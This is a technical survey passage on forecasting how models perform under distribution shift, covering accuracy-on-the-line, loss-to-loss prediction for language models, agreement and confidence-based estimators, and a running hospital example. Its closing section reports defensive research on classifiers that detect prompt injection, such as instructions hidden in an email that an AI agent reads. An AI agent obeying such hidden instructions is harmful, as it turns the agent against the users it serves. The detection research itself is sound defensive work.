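Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data. One model has 90% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another has 95% and 50%. The second has higher ID accuracy (90.5% against 87%) but lower OOD accuracy (72.5% against 75%). With these proportions, the ranking reverses whenever a model loses between one and nine points on the minority for each point it gains on the majority.

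Liang and colleagues found that the models' majority and minority accuracies fell close to a curve, which they call a moon shape. In three of the datasets, the minority examples broke a spurious correlation in the training data, such as most cats being photographed indoors and most dogs outdoors. The curve was most pronounced on these datasets and remained on the probit scale. Part of it could slope downwards, so that models with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy. In the other three datasets, the minority was rare but there was no spurious correlation, and the curve became a straight line on the probit scale.

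To test whether the spurious correlation caused the curve, they strengthened the correlation in steps while keeping the number of training images and the size of each class and each group fixed. The curve became more pronounced with each step. The models still followed a curve early and late in training, with and without pretraining, and with three training methods designed to resist distribution shift.

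If the relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy is a curve rather than a cloud of points, it still allows a good forecast if its shape has been measured. Fitting a straight line to the curve tends to overestimate OOD accuracy. A correlation coefficient can also hide the curvature, because it can be high and positive even when the curve rises for most models and falls for a few.

### Are the benchmarks too easy on spurious features?

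Many public datasets show a rising line even though reversals are possible. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these datasets don't contain the kind of shift that would expose a spurious feature. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to do so, and show that the linear trend disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a simple version of the condition, which is that the spurious correlation must reverse in the OOD data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the two-feature example, only the severe shift would meet this condition.

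Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a classifier for collapsed lungs. In the classifier's dataset, many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on any test set with the same pattern, including one from another hospital that also takes X-rays after treatment. It would fail on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

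Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still showed a linear trend. They recommend testing robustness on the few that don't, and building new datasets around events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic. They also warn against averaging results over datasets, because an average can hide the few where a method fails.

So a rising line in another study shows that higher ID accuracy helped under that particular shift, but the models on it may still rely on features that would mislead them under other shifts. A dataset without a linear trend isn't necessarily a good test of spurious features, however, because small test sets or a narrow range of ID accuracies can also destroy the trend. And a hospital whose patients differ only mildly from the training data may be better served by a benchmark with a linear trend, because it wants to know how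 models perform under the shift it will face.

### Signs to check for

A developer can check for several of these problems before deployment, ideally with labelled slides from a known hospital that contributed no training data.

- **Seeds that disagree.** Train the same model with several seeds. If their ID accuracies match but their accuracies at the left-out hospital differ by more than sampling error, the task is underspecified, and ID accuracy can't be used to choose between the runs.
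- **An early peak.** Save each model after every epoch and plot its two accuracies separately from those of other models. If accuracy at the left-out hospital peaks and then falls while ID accuracy keeps rising, stop training earlier. Confirm the choice on a second hospital, since the peak may be partly luck.
- **Perfect training accuracy on imperfect labels.** Ask a second pathologist to check a random sample of training labels. If a substantial share are wrong and the model still fits nearly all of them, compare it with a version that had stronger regularisation or less training.
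- **A suspected shortcut.** Test the model on cases where the shortcut and the correct answer disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a chest tube and healthy lungs with one. A large drop in accuracy on these cases is a warning even if they are too rare to affect the average.
- **Groups that trade off.** Plot each model's accuracy on the most common group against its accuracy on a rarer one, as Liang and colleagues recommend. If the points bend downwards at the right, the models with the highest ID accuracy may be the wrong ones for a hospital that sees more of the rarer group.

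## Held-out loss and accuracy as predictors for language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers first train the model on a huge mix of web pages, books, code and other text, a stage called pretraining. Many then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the work they want it to do.

"In-distribution" can mean two things. For a pretrained model, ID data are held-out text from the pretraining mix, and the usual metric is loss per token. For a fine-tuned model, they are held-out examples from the fine-tuning set, and the metric is often accuracy. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on replies its staff wrote to patients last year, a new clinic's messages are OOD relative to those replies, even if the pretraining mix contained plenty of similar text.

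### From one loss to another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, pretrained 88 models on each of six datasets, which ranged from web pages to almost pure code. The models had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Among models with the same pretraining data, loss on that data predicted loss on other data through a shifted power law:

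L_OOD ≈ K × (L_ID − E_ID)^κ + E_OOD

L_ID is a model's loss on its pretraining distribution, and L_OOD is its loss on the other data. E_ID is the lowest loss a model of unlimited size could reach on the pretraining distribution, given unlimited data from it. It is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. E_OOD is the loss the same ideal model would have on the other data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated E_ID and E_OOD from how loss falls as models and datasets grow, and then fitted K, which scales the curve, and κ, which bends it.

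An invented example with K = 1, E_ID = 2 and E_OOD = 1 shows what κ does.

| ID loss | OOD loss if κ = 1.5 | OOD loss if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.50 | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.50 |

With κ = 1.5, each further cut in ID loss brings less OOD improvement. The models pretrained on web text showed this pattern when tested on code, where getting better at English helped less and less. With κ = 0.5, each further cut brings more improvement, and most of the multiple-choice tests in the study had a κ below 1.

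The curves fitted the results well and usually extrapolated to models of 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times as much computation as the largest model used in the fit. But they often levelled off well above the loss that models reached when trained directly on the other dataset. Lowering ID loss alone therefore can't make up for a kind of text missing from the pretraining mix.

### The pretraining data set the curve

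Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what determines the curve by comparing more than 6,000 saved versions of models, changing one part of the training at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference, and the architecture and tokeniser made little difference. Changing the pretraining data moved models onto a clearly different curve. CLIP's robustness also depended mainly on its training images.

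Their results for three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, show how much the data can matter. The test loss is measured on the correct answers to questions from five benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Loss on held-out text from the same source | Average loss on five text collections | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
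| The Pile, mixed sources | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4, general web pages | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The model trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on held-out text by either measure, but the FineWeb-Edu model did best on the tests. The losses in the first column are hard to compare because some collections of text are easier to predict than others. The second column avoids that problem, but the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models tie on it and still differ by 0.74 on the tests. Most of this gap comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, where the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense.

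Replacing Llama with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way, changed the average test loss by at most 0.16 at this size. So held-out loss works well for comparing models with the same pretraining data, but much less well for comparing models from different developers. Even when the pretraining data is the same, held-out loss is probably a worse predictor than it appears, because each curve includes many half-trained models, which widen the range of losses.

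A developer who changes the data mix can reuse results from models trained on the old mix. Brandfonbrener and colleagues paired eight small models trained on a new dataset with models of the same size trained on the old one. They fitted a curve that predicts the new models' test loss from the old models' pretraining loss, and used it to forecast the test loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on the new data. The table compares the average error of these forecasts with that of two simpler methods.

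| Test | Fitted curve | Extrapolating from computation alone | Assuming the new data change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

The last column gives the error from applying the old result to the new data unchanged. Most of the improvement comes from having any small models trained on the new data. The old models add less, and they didn't help on the science and engineering questions.

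### From loss to accuracy

Users care about right answers, and loss is only indirectly related to them. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and 0.05 to a wrong one. Raising the correct answer's probability to 0.04 cuts the loss on that answer from 3.9 to 3.2, but the model still chooses the wrong one. Raising it to 0.06 cuts the loss by only another 0.4, but the model now chooses correctly. If the wrong answer's probability also rises, the model may still choose it.

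Over many questions, accuracy therefore tends to stay near chance, climb steeply and then level off. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(α(L − β)))

Here L is the loss, γ is the accuracy of random guessing, β is the loss at the midpoint of the rise in accuracy, and α is the steepness of that rise. With γ = 0.25, β = 2 and α = 6, cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 raises accuracy from 25% to only 29%, but cutting it from 2.5 to 2.0 raises accuracy to 62.5%. Near that midpoint, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss causes an error of about 11 percentage points in the predicted accuracy.

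Real models also show the flat part of the curve. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study, a Mamba model never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, although its loss on the correct answers fell along the expected curve. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found loss more stable than accuracy on single tasks. They cite work by Gadre and colleagues that predicted accuracy from loss, but only as an average over many carefully selected tasks.

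### Chemical models that got worse as their loss fell

Chemical language models read molecules written as strings of symbols. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained such models to fill in hidden symbols, using up to 42 billion tokens. They tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. For each task, they either fine-tuned the whole network or froze it and trained only a simple final layer.

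Pretraining loss fell whenever they used a larger model, more data or longer training. The test results depended on which of these they had changed:

- Larger models usually did better on the tests.
- More data helped at first, from 0.7 to 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains shrank and some results got worse.
- Longer training helped least. With the network frozen, versions with lower pretraining loss did worse on 26 of the 36 tasks. Average results peaked before the model had gone through its training data once.

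The loss also fell on the test molecules, meaning that the model kept getting better at filling in their hidden symbols, but this skill stopped helping it to predict their properties. The shift that mattered was in the task, not in the difference between pretraining and test molecules, so no measure of distance between the molecules would have revealed it. Sagawa and Kojima also tried two more elaborate predictors, one based on the curvature of the loss and the other on the direction of training updates, but neither was reliable.

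The result for longer training comes from 17 saved versions of one model with under 5 million parameters. Two thirds of the tasks involve predicting quantum-chemical properties, so the 26 negative correlations are not independent. They are still a good reason to test several saved versions on the intended task rather than just choosing the one with the lowest loss.

### Validation text made for the purpose

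Sun and colleagues measured loss on different text because ordinary held-out loss predicted accuracy poorly. They had trained three models with different architectures and data mixes, and no single curve related held-out loss to accuracy across all three. Giving more weight to informative tokens didn't solve the problem. The relation between held-out loss and accuracy also changed abruptly when they switched the training data partway through a run.

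Sun and colleagues start with the questions in several benchmarks on one subject. A language model extracts the concepts the questions rely on, a search finds web passages about those concepts, and a second model discards irrelevant passages. The first model then rewrites the rest into new explanations and worked problems. This produces about 86,000 texts in six domains, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They call the texts OOD because none of them comes from any model's training mix.

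Loss on the new texts followed one curve per domain across many open models, and the relation held after the switch in training data. The average squared error was 0.0015, or a typical error of about 4 accuracy points. That is accurate enough to separate weak models from strong ones but not to rank several good ones.

This success is partly expected, because the texts derive from the benchmarks whose scores they predict. A hospital could not assume that a model's loss on general-knowledge texts would predict how well it answers patients' questions. Still, the result agrees with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that, for images, error on additional OOD datasets was a better predictor than ID error.

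### Fine-tuned models on seven other test sets

ID data are much easier to define for fine-tuned models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a December 2025 preprint later expanded for the Findings of ACL 2026, covers the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM model families. The team fine-tuned each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. They then tested it on the other dataset and six more. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for models fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

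| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| MNLI, many genres | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| SciTail, science exams | 76.8% | 60.7% | 62.6% |
| RTE, general | 70.7% | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| HANS, built to expose shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| WNLI, pronouns | 52.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
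| PAWS, reworded sentences | 49.7% | 69.6% | 76.3% |

The three models' ID scores differ by less than two points. OPT 30B scores 86.0% on MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS, where the other two do far better. On SciTail, it beats both by at least 14 points. A developer would not have foreseen its failure on PAWS from its ID accuracy or its MNLI score.

To find out whether success on one OOD test goes with success on another, the team used partial correlation. Two OOD scores may rise together only because both rise with ID accuracy, so they first removed that common part. For each OOD test, they fitted a flexible curve f that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy across the saved versions of a model during fine-tuning. The gap between a version's actual OOD accuracy and the curve is its effective robustness on that test, and the partial correlation between two OOD tests is the Pearson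 correlation between these gaps. If f is a straight line, it equals

(r₁₂ − r₁ r₂) / √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

where r₁₂ is the ordinary correlation between the two OOD scores, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.8 with ID accuracy. The partial correlation is then (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so nearly all of the apparent agreement came from ID accuracy.

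The real partial correlations showed no general pattern across test sets, model sizes or fine-tuning datasets. For example, after fine-tuning on MNLI, the partial correlation between RTE and ANLI was −0.95 for OLMo2 13B and 0.62 for OLMo2 32B. SmolLM's partial correlations were higher on average than those of an OPT model of similar size. This may mean that newer models generalise more consistently, but the comparison covers only two models.

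Each of these figures comes from saved versions of a single model. Neighbouring versions are very similar, so extreme values like −0.95 are less certain than they look. The figures also describe how OOD tests relate to each other, so the fitted curves are more direct evidence about ID accuracy. On average, the curves explained 62% of the variation in OOD accuracy, compared with 45% for straight lines, but the share varied widely. For OLMo2 32B fine-tuned on 32 SNLI examples, it was 86% on RTE and 23% on MNLI.

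### Easy and hard questions

A shift can also consist of harder or easier questions of the same kind. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the published answers of thousands of language models. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

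Here θ is a model's ability and b is a question's difficulty. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

The gains from fine-tuning were usually largest on groups of questions about as hard as the training questions. They shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. Fine-tuning barely helped on ARC. On a set of school mathematics problems, it helped Qwen models at many difficulty levels but mostly did not help Llama models.

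Under the Rasch formula, as in Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty, harder questions lower every model's score without changing the ranking. Fine-tuning on one difficulty level can break this pattern, because a model that improves on hard questions may get worse on easy ones. Kordi and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a model that does well on a very hard benchmark also does well on simpler questions.

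Some earlier studies found that training on easy questions works nearly as well for hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suspect this is because those studies used human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade, which had little relation to how difficult the questions were for models. A "hard" set chosen this way contains many questions that are easy for a model.

Small groups weaken some of the evidence. Each ARC group has only 117 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The study also reports no score on held-out questions from the training group, so we can't tell how well ID accuracy would have predicted the other scores.

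### Real users

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, study the situation closest to the hospital's. They built 192 shifts from English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to OpenAI's models. For each shift, they fine-tuned one model on data from an earlier period, another group of users or another place, and an "oracle" model on data like the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answer.

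The shift in prompts was measured with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and is close to 1 when they are alike. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

| Shift | Average MAUVE | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other users, grouped by start date and activity | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shifted models lost 73% of comparisons on average. An answer can lose narrowly and still be useful, so this is not a 73% drop in accuracy.

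Prompts shifted least between user groups, yet the models lost almost as often there as between places, where the shift was far larger. In the time comparisons, longer delays went with larger shifts and more losses. The size of the shift therefore helped predict losses within one kind of shift but was misleading when comparing different kinds, much as with images and molecules.

The time comparison was also closer by design, because the oracle's training data included the older months. The results for users and places are harder to explain. Each group in turn supplied the training data for the shifted model and for the oracle, so better data from one group can't explain them. But the published results don't include a comparison between two models trained on random samples, and one AI judge evaluated every comparison, so human judges need to check such lopsided results. Seegmiller and Preum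 didn't test whether a model's score on familiar prompts predicts its score on new ones, which is what the hospital would need to know.

### Small models and newer ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The loss-to-loss curves come mainly from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the chemical models had at most 204 million. The experiments on difficulty and real prompts used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. OPT, which showed the sharpest contrast between test sets, dates from 2022. SuperValid includes the most recent models, among them Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, but it tests them on specially written texts rather than measuring ordinary held-out loss.

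Some of the patterns hardly changed with model size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same curves for small and large models, and Kordi and colleagues saw similar limits from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Neither result covers models that reason at length before answering. For those models, the loss on a short correct answer may be a poor predictor of whether the model will reach it.

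## Forecasting deployment error from held-out data

How well anyone can forecast a model's OOD error depends mainly on what data they have from where it will be used. A hospital that has already tested several tumour classifiers on its own labelled slides can fit a line to their results. A hospital with only unlabelled slides has to make stronger assumptions. A developer with no data from outside the training hospitals can't forecast the level of error.

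### Labelled deployment data for earlier models

Suppose the hospital has scored some earlier classifiers on its own slides, and their accuracies follow a linear trend on the probit scale. Least squares gives the slope a and the intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Let a be 0.7 and b be −0.2, and let a new classifier have 92% ID accuracy. On the probit scale, 92% is 1.405. Multiplying by 0.7 and subtracting 0.2 gives 0.78, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 78%.

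If the earlier classifiers' distances from the line have a standard deviation of 0.1 probit units, a 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98, or from about 72% to 84% accuracy. This treats the line as exactly known. With n earlier models, the margin on either side of the forecast is

margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the distances from the line, x is the new model's ID accuracy on the probit scale, and xᵢ and x̄ are the earlier models' values and their average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The table assumes that the earlier models' ID accuracies are centred on 88.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 probit units.

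| Earlier models | 95% interval for the new model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 66% to 87% |
| 8 | 70% to 85% |
| 30 | 72% to 84% |

After that, adding more models barely narrows the interval, because the scatter around the line remains. The scatter also limits how well the hospital can use the line to rank models. A rival model with 93% ID accuracy has a forecast of 80%, but it has only about a 64% chance of being the better one if the two models' distances from the line are independent.

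The formula doesn't account for a new model that follows a different line, as models with different pretraining data often do. It also doesn't account for sampling error shared by all the earlier scores, which shifts the whole line. A good check is to refit the line without the most recent models and see whether their accuracies fall inside the resulting intervals.

### A few labels for the new model

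The hospital can also have a pathologist label some slides and measure the new classifier's accuracy directly. Near 78% accuracy, a scatter of 0.1 probit units around the line is about 2.9 percentage points, the same as the standard error of a direct estimate from 200 independent slides. A prediction from the line is therefore more precise than a direct estimate from 50 slides but less precise than one from 1,000.

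| Labelled slides | Standard error, direct estimate | Standard error, combined with the line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 200 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |

The two estimates can be averaged, with each weighted by one over its squared standard error. If 100 labelled slides give an accuracy of 72%, with a standard error of 4.5 points, and the line predicts 78%, the combined estimate is about 76%, give or take 5 points.

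This only makes sense if the two estimates are compatible. If the 100 slides had given 60%, the gap of 18 points would be more than three times its standard error, and the hospital should stop using the line and label more slides. The direct estimate needs no assumption about other models, but the slides must be a random sample. Using only slides that doctors sent for a second opinion, for example, would make the classifier look worse than it is.

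Choosing between two classifiers takes fewer labels. When they give the same answer on a slide, both are right or both are wrong, so labelling that slide doesn't help show which is more accurate. If they disagree on 150 of 2,000 slides, labelling those 150 is enough to find out which is more accurate on all 2,000.

### Unlabelled data and agreement between models

Without labels, the hospital can still count how often two classifiers disagree. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks that differed only in random seed or data order. The two networks in a pair disagreed on nearly as many test images as each got wrong.

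The error rate of a training run provably equals, on average, the rate at which two runs disagree, if the runs, taken together, are calibrated. Suppose 70% of runs would call a certain kind of slide "tumour", and 70% of such slides do contain one. A random run is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If only half of such slides contained a tumour at a new hospital, the error would rise to 0.50 but the disagreement would stay at 0.42. Calibration often fails under shift, and on PACS the equality held for many pairs of styles but not for all.

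Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, don't need the two rates to be equal. They compared agreement on ID data with agreement on OOD data, for many pairs of networks on more than 20 benchmarks. Wherever the networks' accuracies followed a clear line on the probit scale, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Where accuracies didn't follow a line, agreements didn't either. A developer can therefore estimate the accuracy line without any OOD labels:

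1. Take at least three neural networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on the ID data and on the unlabelled OOD data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, apply its slope and intercept to each network's ID accuracy.

Suppose networks A, B and C have ID accuracies of 92%, 90% and 85%, and agree as follows.

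| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 91% | 78% |
| A and C | 87% | 71% |
| B and C | 86% | 72% |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of −0.33, which gives forecasts of 79%, 76% and 70%. These always keep the models in the order of their ID accuracies if the slope is positive. A refined version also uses each network's own OOD agreements. With z for a value on the probit scale, every pair gives one equation:

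[z(OOD₁) + z(OOD₂)] / 2 = z(OOD agreement) + a × ( [z(ID₁) + z(ID₂)] / 2 − z(ID agreement) )

ID₁ and OOD₁ are the first network's two accuracies, and a is the slope. Solving the three equations gives 78% for A, 79% for B and 69% for C. B is now slightly ahead of A because it agrees more often with C on the new data. Three pairs are too few to judge the fit of a line, so a hospital should use more networks. If it has no others, it can use versions of one network saved during training. Estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.2 points on the first CIFAR-10 rebuild and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

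The next table gives the average error of the refined forecasts in percentage points. ATC is a rival method based on confidence.

| OOD data | R² of agreement | Error, agreement method | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CIFAR-10 rebuild | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Second CIFAR-10 rebuild | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
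| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The main advantage of agreement is that a low R² shows when not to rely on the forecast, as a hospital would have seen on Camelyon17. A high R² doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, however. On the second CIFAR-10 rebuild the R² was 0.996, but the agreement line was noticeably steeper than the accuracy line, and the forecasts were off by about four points.

The method also works only for neural networks. Random forests and other older models can follow clear lines in both accuracy and agreement, but the two lines don't match. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, add that both trends weaken on corrupted images as the models' calibration error rises. They found that comparing the networks' full probabilities instead of just their answers improved the forecasts in 17 of 22 cases with strong trends, but across all the corruptions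 of CIFAR-10, comparing only the answers gave a lower median error.

### Fine-tuned models agree too much

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start out almost identical and change little, so they tend to make the same mistakes on new data. Their OOD agreement stays high while their accuracy falls, which makes the forecast too optimistic. Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), tried three ways to make the fine-tuned copies differ: randomly initializing the final layer, changing the order of training examples, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data.

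Only the random final layers reliably made the two lines match. For CLIP models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the forecasts were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37% with different orders and 36% with different subsets. For language models answering questions about Amazon reviews, the errors were 6%, 10% and 16%. For a CLIP model with 70% accuracy, even a 15% error would be about 10 points.

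Another option is to fine-tune several different pretrained models. On language tasks, these models followed a common line in both accuracy and agreement. This is riskier for images, where different pretraining data can put models on different lines. A hospital that fine-tunes one general image model should therefore give each copy a new random final layer instead of only shuffling the slides.

### Confidence thresholds

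The simplest way to forecast accuracy from a single model's confidence is to average that confidence over the new data, but models are often overconfident there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort examples. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 held-out slides right. ATC sets a confidence threshold, say 0.71, so that exactly 50 of those slides fall below it. If 180 of 1,000 unlabelled slides from the new hospital fall below 0.71, the forecast is 82% accuracy. The forecast is correct if the number of slides below the threshold equals the number the classifier gets wrong, even if they are not the same slides.

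This table gives average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling on ID data. ATC here measures confidence by the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to new photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
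| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, each class contains kinds of animal or object that were missing from the training data. ATC was still the best method tested, but its forecasts were typically off by 11 to 18 points, which makes them of little use. A hospital faces a similar shift when it sees rare tumours that were missing from the training slides.

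Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every shift, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To see why, imagine a classifier that calls a slide "tumour" whenever a certain pattern appears. At the old hospitals, half the slides contain tumours, and the pattern appears on 90% of those and 30% of healthy ones, so accuracy is 80%. At the new hospital, the pattern appears on 78% of slides instead of 60%. There are at least two possible reasons:

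- More patients have tumours. If 80% of slides now contain one and the pattern is as common as before within each group, accuracy rises to 86%.
- The mix of slides has changed, but a slide with the pattern is as likely to contain a tumour as before. Accuracy then falls to 78%.

The unlabelled slides would look the same either way, so the hospital needs other information to tell which explanation is right. Agreement between models doesn't solve this problem either, because if the new hospital's pathologists used a stricter definition of a tumour, every classifier's accuracy might change without any change in its answers.

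### How the label-free methods compare

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues compared ten label-free methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. To measure how well each method ranked the models, they computed Spearman's correlation between its scores and the true OOD accuracies. The table shows three of the four methods that did best overall. COTT compares a model's predictions on the new data with the mix of labels in the ID data.

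| OOD data | ATC | COTT | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.88 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.53 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which most earlier studies had used to test them. They did worst on groups where a spurious correlation no longer holds. A model that has learned to associate water with waterbirds is confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, and other models trained on the same photographs tend to agree with it. When Yu and colleagues tested each class in PACS separately, which creates groups without a strong spurious correlation, the methods still worked. This suggests that the problem is the spurious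 features more than the division into groups.

A negative correlation is worse than none because a hospital that followed the scores would tend to pick the less accurate models, as it would have with the agreement scores on Camelyon17. This is consistent with the moderate errors Baek and colleagues reported on the same dataset, since a method can estimate accuracy roughly and still rank the models badly.

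More recent methods try to get more out of each prediction. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, work with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They place reference points, called anchors, among the logits of held-out ID examples, and learn which regions contain mostly right answers and which mostly wrong ones. For a new example,

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^−S), where S = Σⱼ pⱼ × exp(−vⱼ² dⱼ²)

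Here dⱼ is the distance to anchor j, pⱼ is that anchor's strength (positive where answers tend to be right), and vⱼ sets how quickly its influence fades. The forecast is the average over all new examples. If an example lies far from every anchor, ALSA treats the model's answer as a guess.

ALSA's average error was below 10 points on every dataset tested. On Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from three sources, ATC's average error was 42 points and ALSA's was 8. But ATC was often better on milder shifts, with errors of 0.8 points against 3.2 on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 2.3 against 4.2 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. ALSA may therefore be the safer choice when a hospital expects a large shift. However, it learns only from ID labels, so it can't detect every confident mistake. Running several methods takes little compute, and a large disagreement between their forecasts is a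 good reason to collect some labels.

### Several source datasets

Developers who have labelled data from several sources can simulate deployment by leaving out one source at a time. With five hospitals, they train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test set once. Of the metrics compared on 172 dataset pairs, error on other OOD datasets was the most reliable predictor of OOD error.

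*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that classifiers for detecting malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent reads, had much lower ROC-AUC scores when whole datasets were held out for testing than under ordinary cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The classifiers are linear models that take a language model's internal activations as input, and the data are about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

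| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The Llama-based classifier had the lowest score in cross-validation but came second on held-out datasets, well ahead of both Qwen versions. Cross-validation was nearly useless for choosing between the four classifiers because all their scores were almost perfect.

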